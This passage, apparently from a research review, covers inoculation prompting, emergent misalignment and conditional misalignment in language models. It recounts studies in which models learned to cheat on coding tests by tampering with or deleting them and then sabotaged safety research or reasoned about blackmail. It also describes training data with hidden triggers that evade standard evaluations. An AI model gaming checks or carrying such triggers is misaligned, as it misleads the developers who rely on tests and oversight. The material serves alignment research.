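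Azarbal and colleagues (2025) developed a version for reinforcement learning called recontextualization, which uses different prompts for producing an answer and for learning from it. For example, the model might answer under an ordinary prompt, and the update would then treat that answer as a response to a prompt that asked for cheating. This avoids encouraging the model to cheat when it answers. According to Tan and colleagues, it can reduce specification gaming, in which a model exploits flaws in how developers score a task.

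Researchers have also left the instruction in place throughout reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, trained models on coding tasks that they could pass by cheating. The models went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, the models still learned to cheat but showed much less of this wider misbehaviour.

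Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the result with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and included hints about how to cheat. In some runs, they also told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that cheating was acceptable here. The models learned to cheat with or without this instruction. Those trained without it became more misaligned on evaluations of deception, blackmail and cooperation with harmful requests, while those trained with it scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

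Jose and Stastny ran each condition five times, so their result is less likely to be a fluke, but they used only one model and one set of tasks. They also cite another replication, in which Golechha and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested. The effect in reinforcement learning therefore looks real but unreliable.

An instruction in the training prompt also reduced misalignment where earlier teaching did not. Jose and Stastny trained other models on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as good. These models then described cheating favourably, but once they learned to cheat, they became more misaligned than models that hadn't been trained on the documents. This suggests that a favourable opinion of cheating isn't enough to prevent misalignment.

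### How close this comes to insufficient justification

In both the human and the model experiments, a learner acts under outside pressure, and researchers later remove the pressure to see what remains. The results of inoculation experiments match the insufficient-justification pattern, since models trained with a strong instruction to misbehave generally misbehave less once it is removed than models trained with a weak one.

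The best human comparison is with Festinger and Carlsmith's bored students rather than the forbidden toy. A model that writes insecure code under a strong instruction is like the students who were paid $20, because it does something it normally wouldn't and has an obvious outside reason. On current evidence, the pattern may even be better established in models than in people, because the replication across 39 laboratories found no effect of choice.

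The forbidden toy experiment involves restraint, and none of these studies trained restraint under a threat, but the equation can be extended to that case. Suppose our coding assistant leaves the tests alone half the time with no special prompt, 70% of the time with a polite request, and 98% of the time with a threat of shutdown. The developers then fine-tune it, with either the request or the threat in the prompt, on examples in which it always leaves the tests alone. With k = 0.8, training with the request raises the rate without the prompt to 74% (0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3), while training with the threat raises it to only 52% (0.5 + 0.8 × 0.02). The milder prompt would produce more lasting restraint, as the milder threat did in Freedman's experiment with the boys.

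This prediction depends on the threat being more effective than the request before training. In the equation, a prompt's strength is how much of the behaviour it elicits, so a polite request that the model always follows counts as stronger pressure than a severe threat it ignores. But the children obeyed both threats. If the request and the threat likewise both raised the assistant's restraint to 98%, the equation would give 52% in both cases, and severity would have no effect.

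The two-cue network avoided this difficulty because the modeller set the outcome to obedience, however low the network's own prediction was. Supervised fine-tuning allows the same kind of gap between prediction and outcome, since the developers can supply an obedient answer that the model would rarely have given. In reinforcement learning, however, the model samples its own answers from its predicted probabilities. If it already obeys every time, it has no error left to learn from, whether the prompt contains a polite request or a threat.

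## Whether the model must understand the stated pressure

Models trained under an instruction to misbehave usually misbehave less once the instruction is gone. One explanation is that the model understands that someone asked for the behaviour, so it has no reason to revise its view of itself, which would be a real counterpart to self-attribution. The other is that the instruction already produces the behaviour and leaves gradient descent little to change, in which case it doesn't matter whether the model understands its situation.

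The basic inoculation experiments fit both explanations, because an English instruction both gives the model a reason for the behaviour and makes the behaviour more likely. Researchers have since found ways to produce one effect without the other.

### What each explanation claims

MacDiarmid and colleagues relied on the first explanation when they advised developers to give models an accurate understanding of their situation during training. Some coding tasks have faulty tests that reward cheating, and even a well-behaved model will learn to cheat on them. If the model understands this, its cheating is weak evidence about its character, much as a student who was paid $20 to make a false statement can attribute the statement to the money.

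The second explanation concerns credit assignment, or which weights should change when an output is right or wrong. In gradient descent, the slope for a weight is the error at its output multiplied by the activation at its input. An instruction to cheat makes cheating more probable, which reduces the error. It also activates the parts of the network that represent the instruction, so much of the remaining change strengthens the connection between the instruction and cheating. Once the developers remove the instruction, that connection has little effect. All this could happen in a model that does not represent the fact that it is in training.

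A method that produces the behaviour without an explanation should give little protection if the model must understand the stated pressure, but should work about as well as a prompt if credit assignment is enough.

### Extra weights in place of an instruction

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replaced the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can attach to a model and detach. They first trained one adapter on answers that showed only the unwanted trait. They then froze it, attached it to the model, and trained a second adapter on answers that showed both a wanted and an unwanted trait. Finally, they removed the first adapter and tested the model with the second.

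In one experiment, the training data was reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The researchers wanted the model to learn to answer in French without becoming broadly misaligned. They trained the first adapter on 5,000 ordinary conversations in which another model had rewritten the answers to be flagrantly misaligned. They trained the second adapter with a prompt that described the model only as a helpful assistant.

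The arithmetic is similar to that for an instruction, because the frozen adapter acts like a threat cue whose weight can't change. Suppose the model gives a reckless answer 12% of the time, so that answer scores 2 points below the safe one. If the frozen adapter adds 4 points, the reckless answer leads by 2 and its probability rises to 88%. A probability of 95% requires a lead of 2.94 points, so the second adapter has to add only 0.94, compared with 4.94 without the first. When the researchers detach the first adapter, the reckless answer falls 1.06 points behind, and the model gives it 26% of the time instead of 95%.

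Riché and colleagues tested nine combinations of model and traits.

| Model | Trait to keep | Trait to suppress |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stating how confident it is | Poetic style |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Citing academic sources | Emergent misalignment from bad medical advice |
| OLMo 2 32B | Technical terms | Emergent misalignment from risky financial advice |
| Qwen2.5 7B | French | Capital letters |
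| Qwen2.5 7B | French | Emergent misalignment from extreme-sports advice |
| Qwen3 32B | Advertising | Emergent misalignment from extreme-sports advice |
| Llama 3.1 70B | French | Writing in a letter-shifting cipher |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Capital letters | Hate speech |
| Gemma 2 27B, without instruction training | Capital letters | Sycophancy |

On average, the basic adapter suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly than prompts did, but it also preserved less of the wanted one. Two variants, which let training turn the frozen adapter down where it wasn't useful, kept more of the wanted trait but suppressed the unwanted one less. Together, the three versions offered the best compromises of any method compared, though the confidence intervals were too wide for Riché and colleagues to say how large the advantage over prompts was. They had favored the prompts by choosing the best of three for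 each of the four emergent-misalignment tests, while making no such choice for the adapters.

An adapter's effect depends on what it contains. A random adapter of the same size gave no protection. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait gave some, but significantly less than one trained on the target trait. In most of the nine tests, attaching the target-trait adapter also lowered the loss at the start of training, as the credit-assignment explanation predicts.

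In the last three tests, instructions couldn't reliably make the untrained model show the unwanted trait. Prompts were among the least effective methods, while all three kinds of adapter worked. One prompt told Qwen to include a hateful sentence in every reply. Qwen had learned to refuse such requests, so the prompt produced little hate speech before training and didn't stop the model from learning it. This result may still fit the understanding explanation, even though the prompt stated plainly that someone wanted the hate speech, because a request is a poor excuse for something one would normally refuse to do. An onlooker who saw a polite assistant turn hateful on request might conclude something about the assistant. If an excuse counts only to the extent that it makes the act likely, the two explanations predict the same result.

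The adapters' success is harder to explain in terms of the model's understanding. A malicious adapter makes the behaviour likely, but the model wouldn't learn from it that anyone had asked for the behaviour or that the task was flawed, so it would have no excuse. This would be true even if the model recognised its own malice. One could argue that it is in some way aware of being malicious, and Tan and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with a hidden trigger agreed that their behaviour depended on an unusual feature of the user's message.

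In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) tested an adapter on three newer models of around 30 billion weights. The training answers combined reckless sports advice with historical background. They wanted the models to keep the historical background, but the adapter erased it. So some of an adapter's protection may come from the model learning less of everything, or from the second adapter learning to work only alongside the first.

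### Adding a direction to the activations

Chen and colleagues (2025) had earlier developed preventative steering, which adds a fixed vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal activations during training. The vector pushes the model towards the unwanted trait, and the developers stop adding it when they deploy the model.

Riché and colleagues built their own vectors in much the same way. They had GPT-4.1 write 50 questions and five pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair asking for the trait and the other for its opposite. They collected the model's answers to the questions under both kinds of prompt, averaged the activations over each set of answers, and subtracted one average from the other. During training, they added five times the resulting vector at one layer, at every position in the text.

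This method retained more of the wanted trait than the basic adapter did, but suppressed the unwanted one less. It also worked in two of the three tests where prompts failed. The vector comes from English instructions, so the model's understanding of language helped create it. But those instructions don't appear in the training that follows, and the same vector is present whatever the user asks. It is hard to see how the model could treat the vector as a reason for its behavior.

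### Prompts about Venus and honey

If an instruction protects a model by explaining its behaviour, an irrelevant sentence should not protect it. Riché and Warncke tested this in February 2026 by putting sentences such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise" in front of every training example and leaving them out of the tests. In several experiments, training with an irrelevant sentence partly or fully suppressed the learned behaviour during the tests.

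Riché and Warncke use the term "conditionalization" for learning a behaviour so that it appears mainly when some feature of the training prompts is present. The two-cue network shows how this can happen with a sentence the learner does not understand. Suppose the sentence and the task both appear in every example and both start with a weight of 0. Their weights grow at the same rate until they add up to 1, when learning stops, so each ends at 0.5. Removing the sentence then halves the strength of the prediction.

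Now suppose the developers rotate through N different sentences. The task's weight grows with every example, but each sentence's weight grows only when that sentence appears. The task's final weight is then

N ÷ (N + 1)

which is 0.5 for one sentence, 0.91 for ten and 0.999 for a thousand. Varying the wording should therefore remove most of this effect. It should not remove protection that comes from what the prompts have in common, such as a request for malice.

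Riché and Warncke compared fixed prompts with rephrased ones, often using thousands of rephrasings. The table gives their ratings of the evidence in seven experiments, most of which repeated earlier work on inoculation.

| What the model learned from | Irrelevant prompts suppressed some traits | Rephrasing brought traits back |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with two styles, such as French and playful | Strong | Strong |
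| Maths answers in capitalised Spanish | No | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong |
| Cheating at simple tasks | Moderate | Strong |
| Code that cheats on tests | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Hostile replies from Reddit | Moderate | Inconclusive |

In the experiments with pairs of styles, a fixed request for the unwanted style suppressed both styles. Rephrasing the request restored most of the wanted style and only slightly increased the unwanted one. With insecure code, however, rephrasing eliminated the reduction in emergent misalignment, and with cheating at simple tasks it eliminated most of the reduction. Even changing the system prompt from Qwen's default in training to "You are a helpful assistant" in testing made the model look considerably less misaligned.

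The exception is capitalised Spanish, where irrelevant sentences made both habits carry over more to new questions. Riché and Warncke didn't expect this, and the two-cue network doesn't predict it either. They also warn that they ran only one random seed for each point on their graphs, used fairly weak models, and studied only supervised fine-tuning on narrow data. Many of the traits were also correlated. They don't think conditionalization explains all of inoculation. Where inoculation works well, they think it is mostly genuine, meaning it affects the unwanted trait more than the others.

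Some prompts that look like inoculations may simply stop the model from learning. Riché and Warncke tried two inoculation prompts in the insecure-code experiment. The one that described general malice failed, while the one that asked for exactly what the training answers contained worked. If a model fully follows such a prompt from the start, it has no error left to learn from.

These results weaken the explanation that a request protects the model because the model understands it. First, irrelevant sentences sometimes protected the model, even though a sentence such as a fact about Venus gives no excuse for bad medical advice. Second, if the protection depended on understanding the request, rephrasing it a thousand ways shouldn't matter much, because the request stays the same. The second argument is less secure, because varied wording may also slow the model's learning of the connection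 between the request and the trait.

The irrelevant sentences also show that reduced surprise can't fully explain credit assignment. Riché and Warncke checked that these sentences didn't elicit the traits before training, so they can't have made the training answers less surprising. The sentences seem to have gained influence merely by being present during training. A small test in *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) found a similar effect with a reserved token, a vocabulary item with no ordinary meaning. After training with the token in the inoculation prompt, the token had become part of what triggered the unwanted trait. The full prompt produced a trait score of 74.4, while the same prompt without the token scored only 17.3.

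A prompt that describes a threat would presumably have this effect too. If our coding assistant learned to leave the tests alone while reading the same threat thousands of times, its restraint could come to depend on that exact sentence. The same could happen with a polite request. Some of the restraint lost when the prompt was removed would then be unrelated to the threat's severity.

### Prompts that acquire a meaning

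Other experiments show that a prompt's meaning does matter. A placebo prompt worded almost like an effective one failed to reduce emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1. Tan and colleagues went further by changing what a prompt meant to Qwen2.5-7B before using it for inoculation.

They first trained the model to answer in capital letters when the prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". With a standard assistant prompt, it answered in normal English. They then fine-tuned it on answers in capitalised Spanish, with one of the two names in the prompt. They tracked the effect under a neutral prompt, as in their earlier experiment with Qwen.

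The Bob prompt suppressed Spanish about as well as the plain instruction to speak Spanish did. The Alice prompt affected capital letters in the expected direction, but clearly less than a plain instruction did. The log probability of uncapitalised Spanish levelled off at about −5 on average, a probability below 1%. Tan and colleagues report that such a prompt works only after the model has learned the fact the prompt relies on. Before the first stage, Bob has no particular connection with Spanish.

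O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried something similar on a much larger scale in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They invented a token for a "quarantine" mode and trained a model with 120 billion weights on about 300 million tokens of documents about that mode. The documents described AI systems that gave harmful answers in quarantine mode and behaved well outside it, and attributed the harm to the mode rather than the AI. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on risky advice, with a prompt placing it in quarantine mode, and tested it without that prompt.

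The model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model fine-tuned with the same prompts but never shown the documents. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. The quarantine prompts alone didn't help, so conditionalization on an unfamiliar phrase can't explain the improvement. Documents about deception or misuse also reduced risky advice to some extent, which suggests the model had learned something about unsafe behaviour in general. The results didn't reliably extend to models with 30 billion and 550 billion weights.

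Ordinary inoculation prompts suppressed risky advice even better in that study. O'Brien and colleagues used 64 rephrasings of the instruction, so its success couldn't have depended on one fixed sentence. At least in a large model, the meaning shared by the rephrasings can provide much of the protection.

### Meaning without self-attribution

None of this requires the model to reason about itself. The prompt "You are Bob" doesn't indicate that anyone wants Spanish or that the Spanish is excusable. Tan and colleagues had already trained the model to produce Spanish after those words, so the Spanish answers in the later training were no longer surprising, and the model had less to learn from them.

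An instruction in English works in the same way, except that the model learned the connection from ordinary text. Suppose the coding assistant is told in Finnish to delete failing tests. If it knows Finnish, the instruction makes deletion more likely and reduces the error in training. If it doesn't, the instruction is about as useful as an unrelated fact. So the model has to understand the instruction well enough to act on it, but it doesn't have to conclude anything about its own character from doing so. A note in the project folder saying that the tests were out of date might work just as well, even though it doesn't request or excuse anything.

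The quarantine documents look like better evidence for self-attribution because they explicitly separate the AI's conduct from its character. But they also contain many examples of harmful answers in quarantine mode. A model that learned only to predict such answers after the token would also have had less to learn from the risky advice.

Tan and colleagues offer an account between these two explanations. They suggest that a model detects malicious intent in its training data and shifts away from its usual helpful character, and that an instruction to be evil explains the malice away. This does involve the model representing what kind of character it is playing. But "malicious" could be a feature of the network that training strengthens or weakens like any other. If the prompt has already activated that feature, the training error will do little to strengthen it further. This can happen without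 the model noticing its own behavior and looking for an explanation.

One of their experiments is hard to reconcile with a simple version of this. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 examples of insecure code with a trigger phrase in the user's message and 6,000 examples of secure code without it. Without inoculation, the trigger later made the model misaligned on other subjects. An inoculation prompt stating that the model had an unusual behaviour whenever the user's message contained an unusual token greatly reduced this misalignment. The prompt didn't mention insecure code or malice, so it is unlikely to have elicited either at the start of training. A prompt that called the model malicious and evil, without mentioning a trigger, was much less effective.

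The model may have used the description to work out what was happening in its training data. The prompt might also have given it an internal representation of "unusual token, unusual behaviour" that training could quickly attach to the insecure code. Riché and Warncke suspect that inoculation often works this way, with the model learning early in training to connect the prompt to the unwanted trait. If so, how strongly a prompt elicits a trait before training would be a useful but incomplete guide to the prompt's effect, which is what they found.

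A token with a learned meaning doesn't always work as well as an English instruction, however. Africa and Holmes trained a new token to stand for a trait, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the trait, and then used the token as the entire inoculation prompt. It worked about as well as English against emergent misalignment but barely helped against sycophancy. After training with the token, one of the models agreed with users' wrong answers 27.4% of the time, compared with 20.1% after training with an English instruction and 29.8% with no inoculation. The English may have conveyed something useful that the token didn't, or the token may have been worse at eliciting sycophancy.

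So credit assignment is probably enough for supervised fine-tuning. This removes some of the apparent support for self-attribution in models, but it doesn't strengthen the objection much. Inoculation still produces a pattern like insufficient justification, and the adapters show that training can assign credit for a behaviour to an outside cause that the model doesn't detect.

### Whether reinforcement learning is different

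The evidence from adapters and irrelevant prompts comes from supervised fine-tuning. A model's understanding of its situation might matter more in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own outputs. A model told that cheating is acceptable may cheat differently or write different reasons for cheating, and the reward then reinforces whatever it wrote.

MacDiarmid and colleagues compared five additions to the training prompt and found that the content mattered. Riché and colleagues cite the finding from that study that inoculation reduced misalignment from cheating by 75–90%. But the content would matter under either explanation, since a sentence can change both how the model interprets its task and how likely it is to cheat.

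*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports on two small Qwen models that could pass arithmetic puzzles by tampering with the test file. With an added instruction during training, the models cheated almost every time. When the researchers removed the instruction for testing, the cheating almost disappeared. The cheating therefore depended on the prompt, but we would need a comparison with an irrelevant sentence to tell whether the instruction's meaning mattered.

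Jose and Stastny's experiment with invented documents separates belief from prompting more directly. After training on documents that described cheating as a way for developers to find and fix flaws, the model defended this view in debates and under hostile prompts. Yet once it had learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ran from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. If believing that its cheating is acceptable protects a model, this model's scores should have been low. Inoculation prompts generally still worked on it, although one had become unreliable.

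Credit assignment may explain this. A prompt is present in training but absent during testing, so whatever training attaches to it goes away too, while a belief stored in the weights remains. This explanation is incomplete, because the documents also made the model quicker to start cheating, which should have left training with less to add.

Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between cheating and misalignment. In a further experiment, they used documents to link cheating with particular ethical views, and models that later learned to cheat adopted those views. Documents could therefore add a new association but not override an old one. Someone who favours the understanding explanation can reply that the model had only learned to talk as if cheating were acceptable, and that a deeper belief would have protected it. Jose and Stastny's results don't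 rule this out, because their tests for the belief measured what the model said and how it judged cheating, and a model with only a shallow belief would pass them too.

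## General dispositions and context-specific avoidance

Freedman's forbidden-toy experiment tested whether restraint lasts, while Lepper's honesty game tested whether it spreads to a different temptation. A developer needs a model's restraint to do both, because people will use the model for things unlike any training task.

A model has a general disposition if it shows a behavioural tendency across contexts unlike those used in training. It shows context-specific avoidance if it avoids a behaviour only when the input resembles situations where training penalised that behaviour. The two look the same on the training tasks, so telling them apart requires testing the model in different contexts.

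Suppose our coding assistant deleted failing tests in 50% of tasks before training and deletes them in 2% afterwards. We now ask it to tidy a spreadsheet whose built-in checks report an error. It can correct the data or switch off the checks, and the original model switched them off 40% of the time. If the trained model does so 6% of the time, the rate has fallen by 34 points on spreadsheets, compared with 48 on code, so about 70% of the restraint has carried over. If it still does so 38% of the time, only about 4% has. We need the original model's rate for this comparison because, if that model had never switched off the checks, we couldn't infer from a rate of zero after training how far the restraint had spread.

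### The fishing trip

Dubiński and colleagues built a case in which ordinary tests miss the problem completely. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were normal recipes without fish. They then asked the model the usual questions for detecting emergent misalignment, and versions of those questions that mentioned the sea.

The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. It also gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% were misaligned when the question specified the maritime industry. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the model did as well as it had before fine-tuning.

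Repeating the standard questions thousands of times wouldn't have revealed this, because none of them mentions fish or the sea. A model that had learned nothing harmful from the recipes would also have scored zero.

Dubiński and colleagues use the term "conditional misalignment" for misalignment that appears only in response to a cue. The cue doesn't limit the kind of misbehavior, so a model that encounters it may give harmful advice or endorse extreme views on subjects unrelated to its training.

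These experiments train models to behave badly, whereas a penalty is supposed to train restraint, but in both cases a developer who runs only the obvious tests will see only good behaviour. The recipe model behaves well as long as nobody mentions the sea, and an assistant with context-specific avoidance would behave well as long as its task looked like the coding tasks used in training.

### Why narrow lessons spread

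A model could learn to write insecure code and otherwise stay as it was. This would fit the training examples just as well as becoming broadly misaligned, so it isn't obvious why the broad change happens.

Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, argue that the broad solution is easier for training to reach. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, summarise the argument as follows. The broad solution is more efficient because it needs a change to the model's weights with a smaller norm, or overall size. It is also more stable. A KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting from the original, can suppress the broad misalignment, but a little further training without the penalty is enough for the misalignment to spread.

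In a small linear network, a smaller weight change can have a broader effect. Suppose one feature has an activation of 3 on every request, and another has an activation of 1 on coding requests and 0 otherwise. Training requires an output of 1 on coding requests. A weight of 1 on the coding feature would achieve this without affecting other requests. A weight of 0.33 on the shared feature would also achieve it, with a third of the change, but would affect every request.

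Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its feature's activation, so weights that start at zero end at 0.3 for the shared feature and 0.1 for the coding feature. On requests unrelated to code, the output is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, almost as high as on coding requests.

How broad a lesson the model learns here depends on how strongly it already represents the general version of the behaviour. As in the two-cue network, a heavier unseen penalty would only make the model learn faster.

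The example also suggests why a narrow solution might not last. Suppose a KL penalty has kept the shared weight at 0, so that the coding weight alone produces the behaviour. Because a language model's error on its training text never quite reaches zero, further training still changes the weights after the developers remove the penalty. Each update then moves the shared weight three times as far as the coding weight, and the behaviour starts to spread.

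Some evidence from real models fits this picture. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules to find a solution that fit the training data equally well but spread less, and found no strong example. However, the activations that test questions produced before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions would later get misaligned answers. So the starting model seems to help determine how far the effects of fine-tuning spread.

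*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), however, describes the cause of the broad generalisation as contested, and cites work in which the measured amount of misalignment changed substantially when different judges scored the same answers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. In its experiments, a few good examples at first appeared to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but much of that recovery came from a difference in the length of the training answers. Once the researchers had matched the lengths, models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. A study of penalty size could easily pick up a similar artefact.

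### Adding good examples to the training data

If a lesson spreads because nothing in the data contradicts the broad version, examples of good behaviour on other subjects should keep it narrow. In the small network, harmless requests on those subjects would require an output of 0 when only the shared feature is active. Given enough training, any share of these examples would push the shared weight to 0 and the coding weight to 1. The model would look normal on most subjects but still behave badly on anything that resembled code.

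Dubiński and colleagues found roughly this when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They tested the models on the standard questions, which had nothing to do with programming, both alone and with a system prompt that asked for each answer as a Python string.

| Model | Share of insecure code | Misaligned with the coding prompt | Misaligned on standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
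| GPT-4o | 20% | 22.3% | below 0.4% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 25.0% | below 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 31.2% | below 2.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 43.3% | below 2.1% |

On the standard tests, even the models trained on 90% insecure code look almost normal. GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on these tests, and 65% of the time when Betley and colleagues worded the prompts to evoke coding. A small share of good examples therefore removed nearly all of the general misbehaviour but left much of the misbehaviour on prompts that evoke coding.

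Training on a larger share of insecure code raised the average rate of misalignment under the coding prompt, but on some questions misalignment peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. To check this, Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three shares, and the difference between the peak and the trough was larger than chance would explain.

They also fine-tuned models on insecure code and then tried to repair them by fine-tuning on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The full 10,000 removed nearly all of GPT-4o's misbehaviour in both contexts, after which it gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time on the standard tests and 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt. The 0.41% is a weak result, since it is about ten answers out of 2,400 (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three training runs).

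A larger gap appeared in the reinforcement-learning experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. Dubiński and colleagues recount that safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained on tests where the model acted as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks. This should worry developers because the safety training worked much less well outside the contexts it covered.

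The classroom control gave a less consistent result. Questions worded like the classroom requests brought out misalignment in GPT-4.1, but in GPT-4o the rate was only 0.3%. GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording, so the classroom wording alone doesn't cause the misalignment. How much misbehaviour appears only with a cue evidently depends on the model as well as the data.

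### Cues that nobody intended

Developers who use inoculation prompting intend the unwanted behaviour to disappear when the prompt is removed, but the model may learn to show it in response to a much wider range of prompts.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious and evil. The trained models behaved well with no system prompt but became misaligned under several innocent ones, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompts didn't have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on models trained on secure code.

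Another experiment used a dataset that makes a model identify as Hitler when a question comes with a particular formatting instruction. Without inoculation, the models did so 31% of the time. The researchers inoculated new models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This removed most of the behaviour when no system prompt was present, but restoring the prompt raised the rate to almost 100%. Telling a model *never* to adopt an unexpected character also restored the behaviour in many cases. The results varied a lot between training runs. With a different inoculation prompt, the model was sensitive only to close variants of that prompt.

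O'Brien and colleagues invented a new token for their quarantine mode, hoping to avoid such accidents. They asked their models for synonyms of the token and put the most common ones in test prompts. Every synonym they tried increased misalignment, even without the token. The token had acquired a meaning during training, so ordinary words with similar meanings could set off the behaviour.

If threats work the same way, a developer can't safely assume that removing a threat from the prompt removes its influence. Suppose the coding assistant learned restraint while reading a warning about shutdown. A later assurance that nobody will shut it down shares most of its words with the warning and might bring the restraint back. An experimenter who used that assurance as the "no threat" condition would then overestimate how much restraint the model had internalised.

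Some training methods reduce the problem. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for them. Restoring the prompt later produced misalignment 21.6% of the time when another model had written the answers, and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. With self-written answers, prompts that merely resembled the original had no visible effect. Adding reasoning traces to the training data also helped. But training on its own answers didn't help Qwen3-32B in a similar test, so that method isn't dependable.

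### Teaching the model to ignore the cue

Consistency training, a more direct approach, teaches a model to respond the same way to two versions of a prompt when the difference between them shouldn't affect its answer. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied it to inoculated models in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*.

They started with models that had learned to give harmful advice under an inoculation prompt and still behaved badly when it was present. They collected about 200 answers from each model without the prompt, when it behaved well. They then put the prompt back before the same questions and fine-tuned each model to give its earlier answers.

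In a post about the work, Gautam and Shah report results for three open models trained on reckless advice about extreme sports. When the inoculation prompt was restored, the models gave misaligned answers 28.9% to 40.4% of the time before consistency training and almost never afterwards. Fine-tuning on 200 ordinary instructions and answers only partly reduced the misalignment, so most of the improvement didn't come from extra training alone.

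The improvement also extended to prompts that the consistency training hadn't used. On the sports data, paraphrases of the inoculation prompt and requests to talk like an extreme-sports professional produced misalignment at most 3% of the time. A prompt telling the model to be malicious and evil still had more effect after training on bad medical or financial advice.

These figures are less precise than they look because each test used only 40 answers per model, five for each of eight questions. A model that gave no bad answers could still have a true rate of bad answers as high as about 7%. Gautam and colleagues also cite work by Africa and Mani showing that consistency training can reinforce misalignment a model already has. This makes sense because the method takes the model's behavior in the context chosen as good and spreads it to other contexts.

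Some of the improvement extended to a different kind of failure. Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma-3-27B to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and it also became less sycophantic. This resembles Lepper's result more than most of the experiments with models do, because the second temptation differed in kind from the first. But the training had nothing to do with the strength of a threat.

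*Don't Inoculate Everything* introduces a remedy applied during the original fine-tuning. Standard inoculation uses the same prompt for every example, so no example shows the model what to do when the prompt is absent. The researchers' earlier write-up describes the boundary of the behaviour as underspecified. Training doesn't determine which other prompts count as similar.

In "stratified inoculation", the researchers set aside a small share of examples, 5% in their main experiments, that show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. They pair these examples with varied prompts, including neutral instructions, irrelevant sentences and instructions *not* to show the unwanted trait. They repeat these examples enough to make up 25% of the training, and use the inoculation prompt for all the other examples.

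*Don't Inoculate Everything* compares this method with standard inoculation on six combinations of models and traits. The unwanted trait appeared less often under unrelated prompts in all six. Broader misalignment also fell in all three combinations that involved harmful advice. The model still showed the trait when the original inoculation prompt asked for it, so the method narrows the range of triggers without removing the behaviour.

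Variety in the prompts contributed to this. Without any repetition, giving the clean examples a single helpful-assistant prompt reduced the unwanted trait on average, and giving them varied prompts reduced it further. The single prompt made one trait, a poetic style, worse. Mistakenly including bad examples in the clean set quickly brought the unwanted trait back, but mistakenly putting good examples in the inoculated set did little harm.

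### Does heavier training spread restraint further?

All of these remedies change what the examples teach. A counterpart to insufficient justification would instead require that training on the same lesson with more or less force changes how broadly the model generalizes it.

Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security. In some runs, they added a KL penalty and varied its weight, λ, which plays the same role as β in reinforcement learning. In others, they left out the penalty and added harmless examples equal to 5% of the training data, choosing examples to which well-behaved models assigned a high probability and misaligned models a low one. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers on questions from the training domain and on general questions outside it, with λ = 0.1 for the KL penalty.

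| Training data | General: no defence | General: KL penalty | General: added examples | Domain: no defence | Domain: KL penalty | Domain: added examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 51.6 | 25.7 | 52.8 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 22.7 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 51.7 | 35.8 | 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 16.8 | 6.6 | 18.2 |

The KL penalty cut general misalignment by more than 90% on every dataset, and misalignment within the training domain by 31% to 62%. Across the values of λ that Kaczér and colleagues tried, models with less general misalignment also tended to learn less of the narrow task. Adding examples reduced general misalignment at least as much but left the narrow behaviour almost unchanged. As Dubiński and colleagues point out, adding examples is a form of data mixing, so a test with suitable cues might reveal more misbehaviour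 than the general questions did.

The KL penalty also interfered with harmless learning. In one task, Kaczér and colleagues changed the meanings of the arithmetic signs. On the three versions with altered signs, the model scored 30% to 38% after ordinary fine-tuning, but at most 1% with the KL penalty. But the penalty did no harm on a Faroese reading test, which the model initially couldn't do at all.

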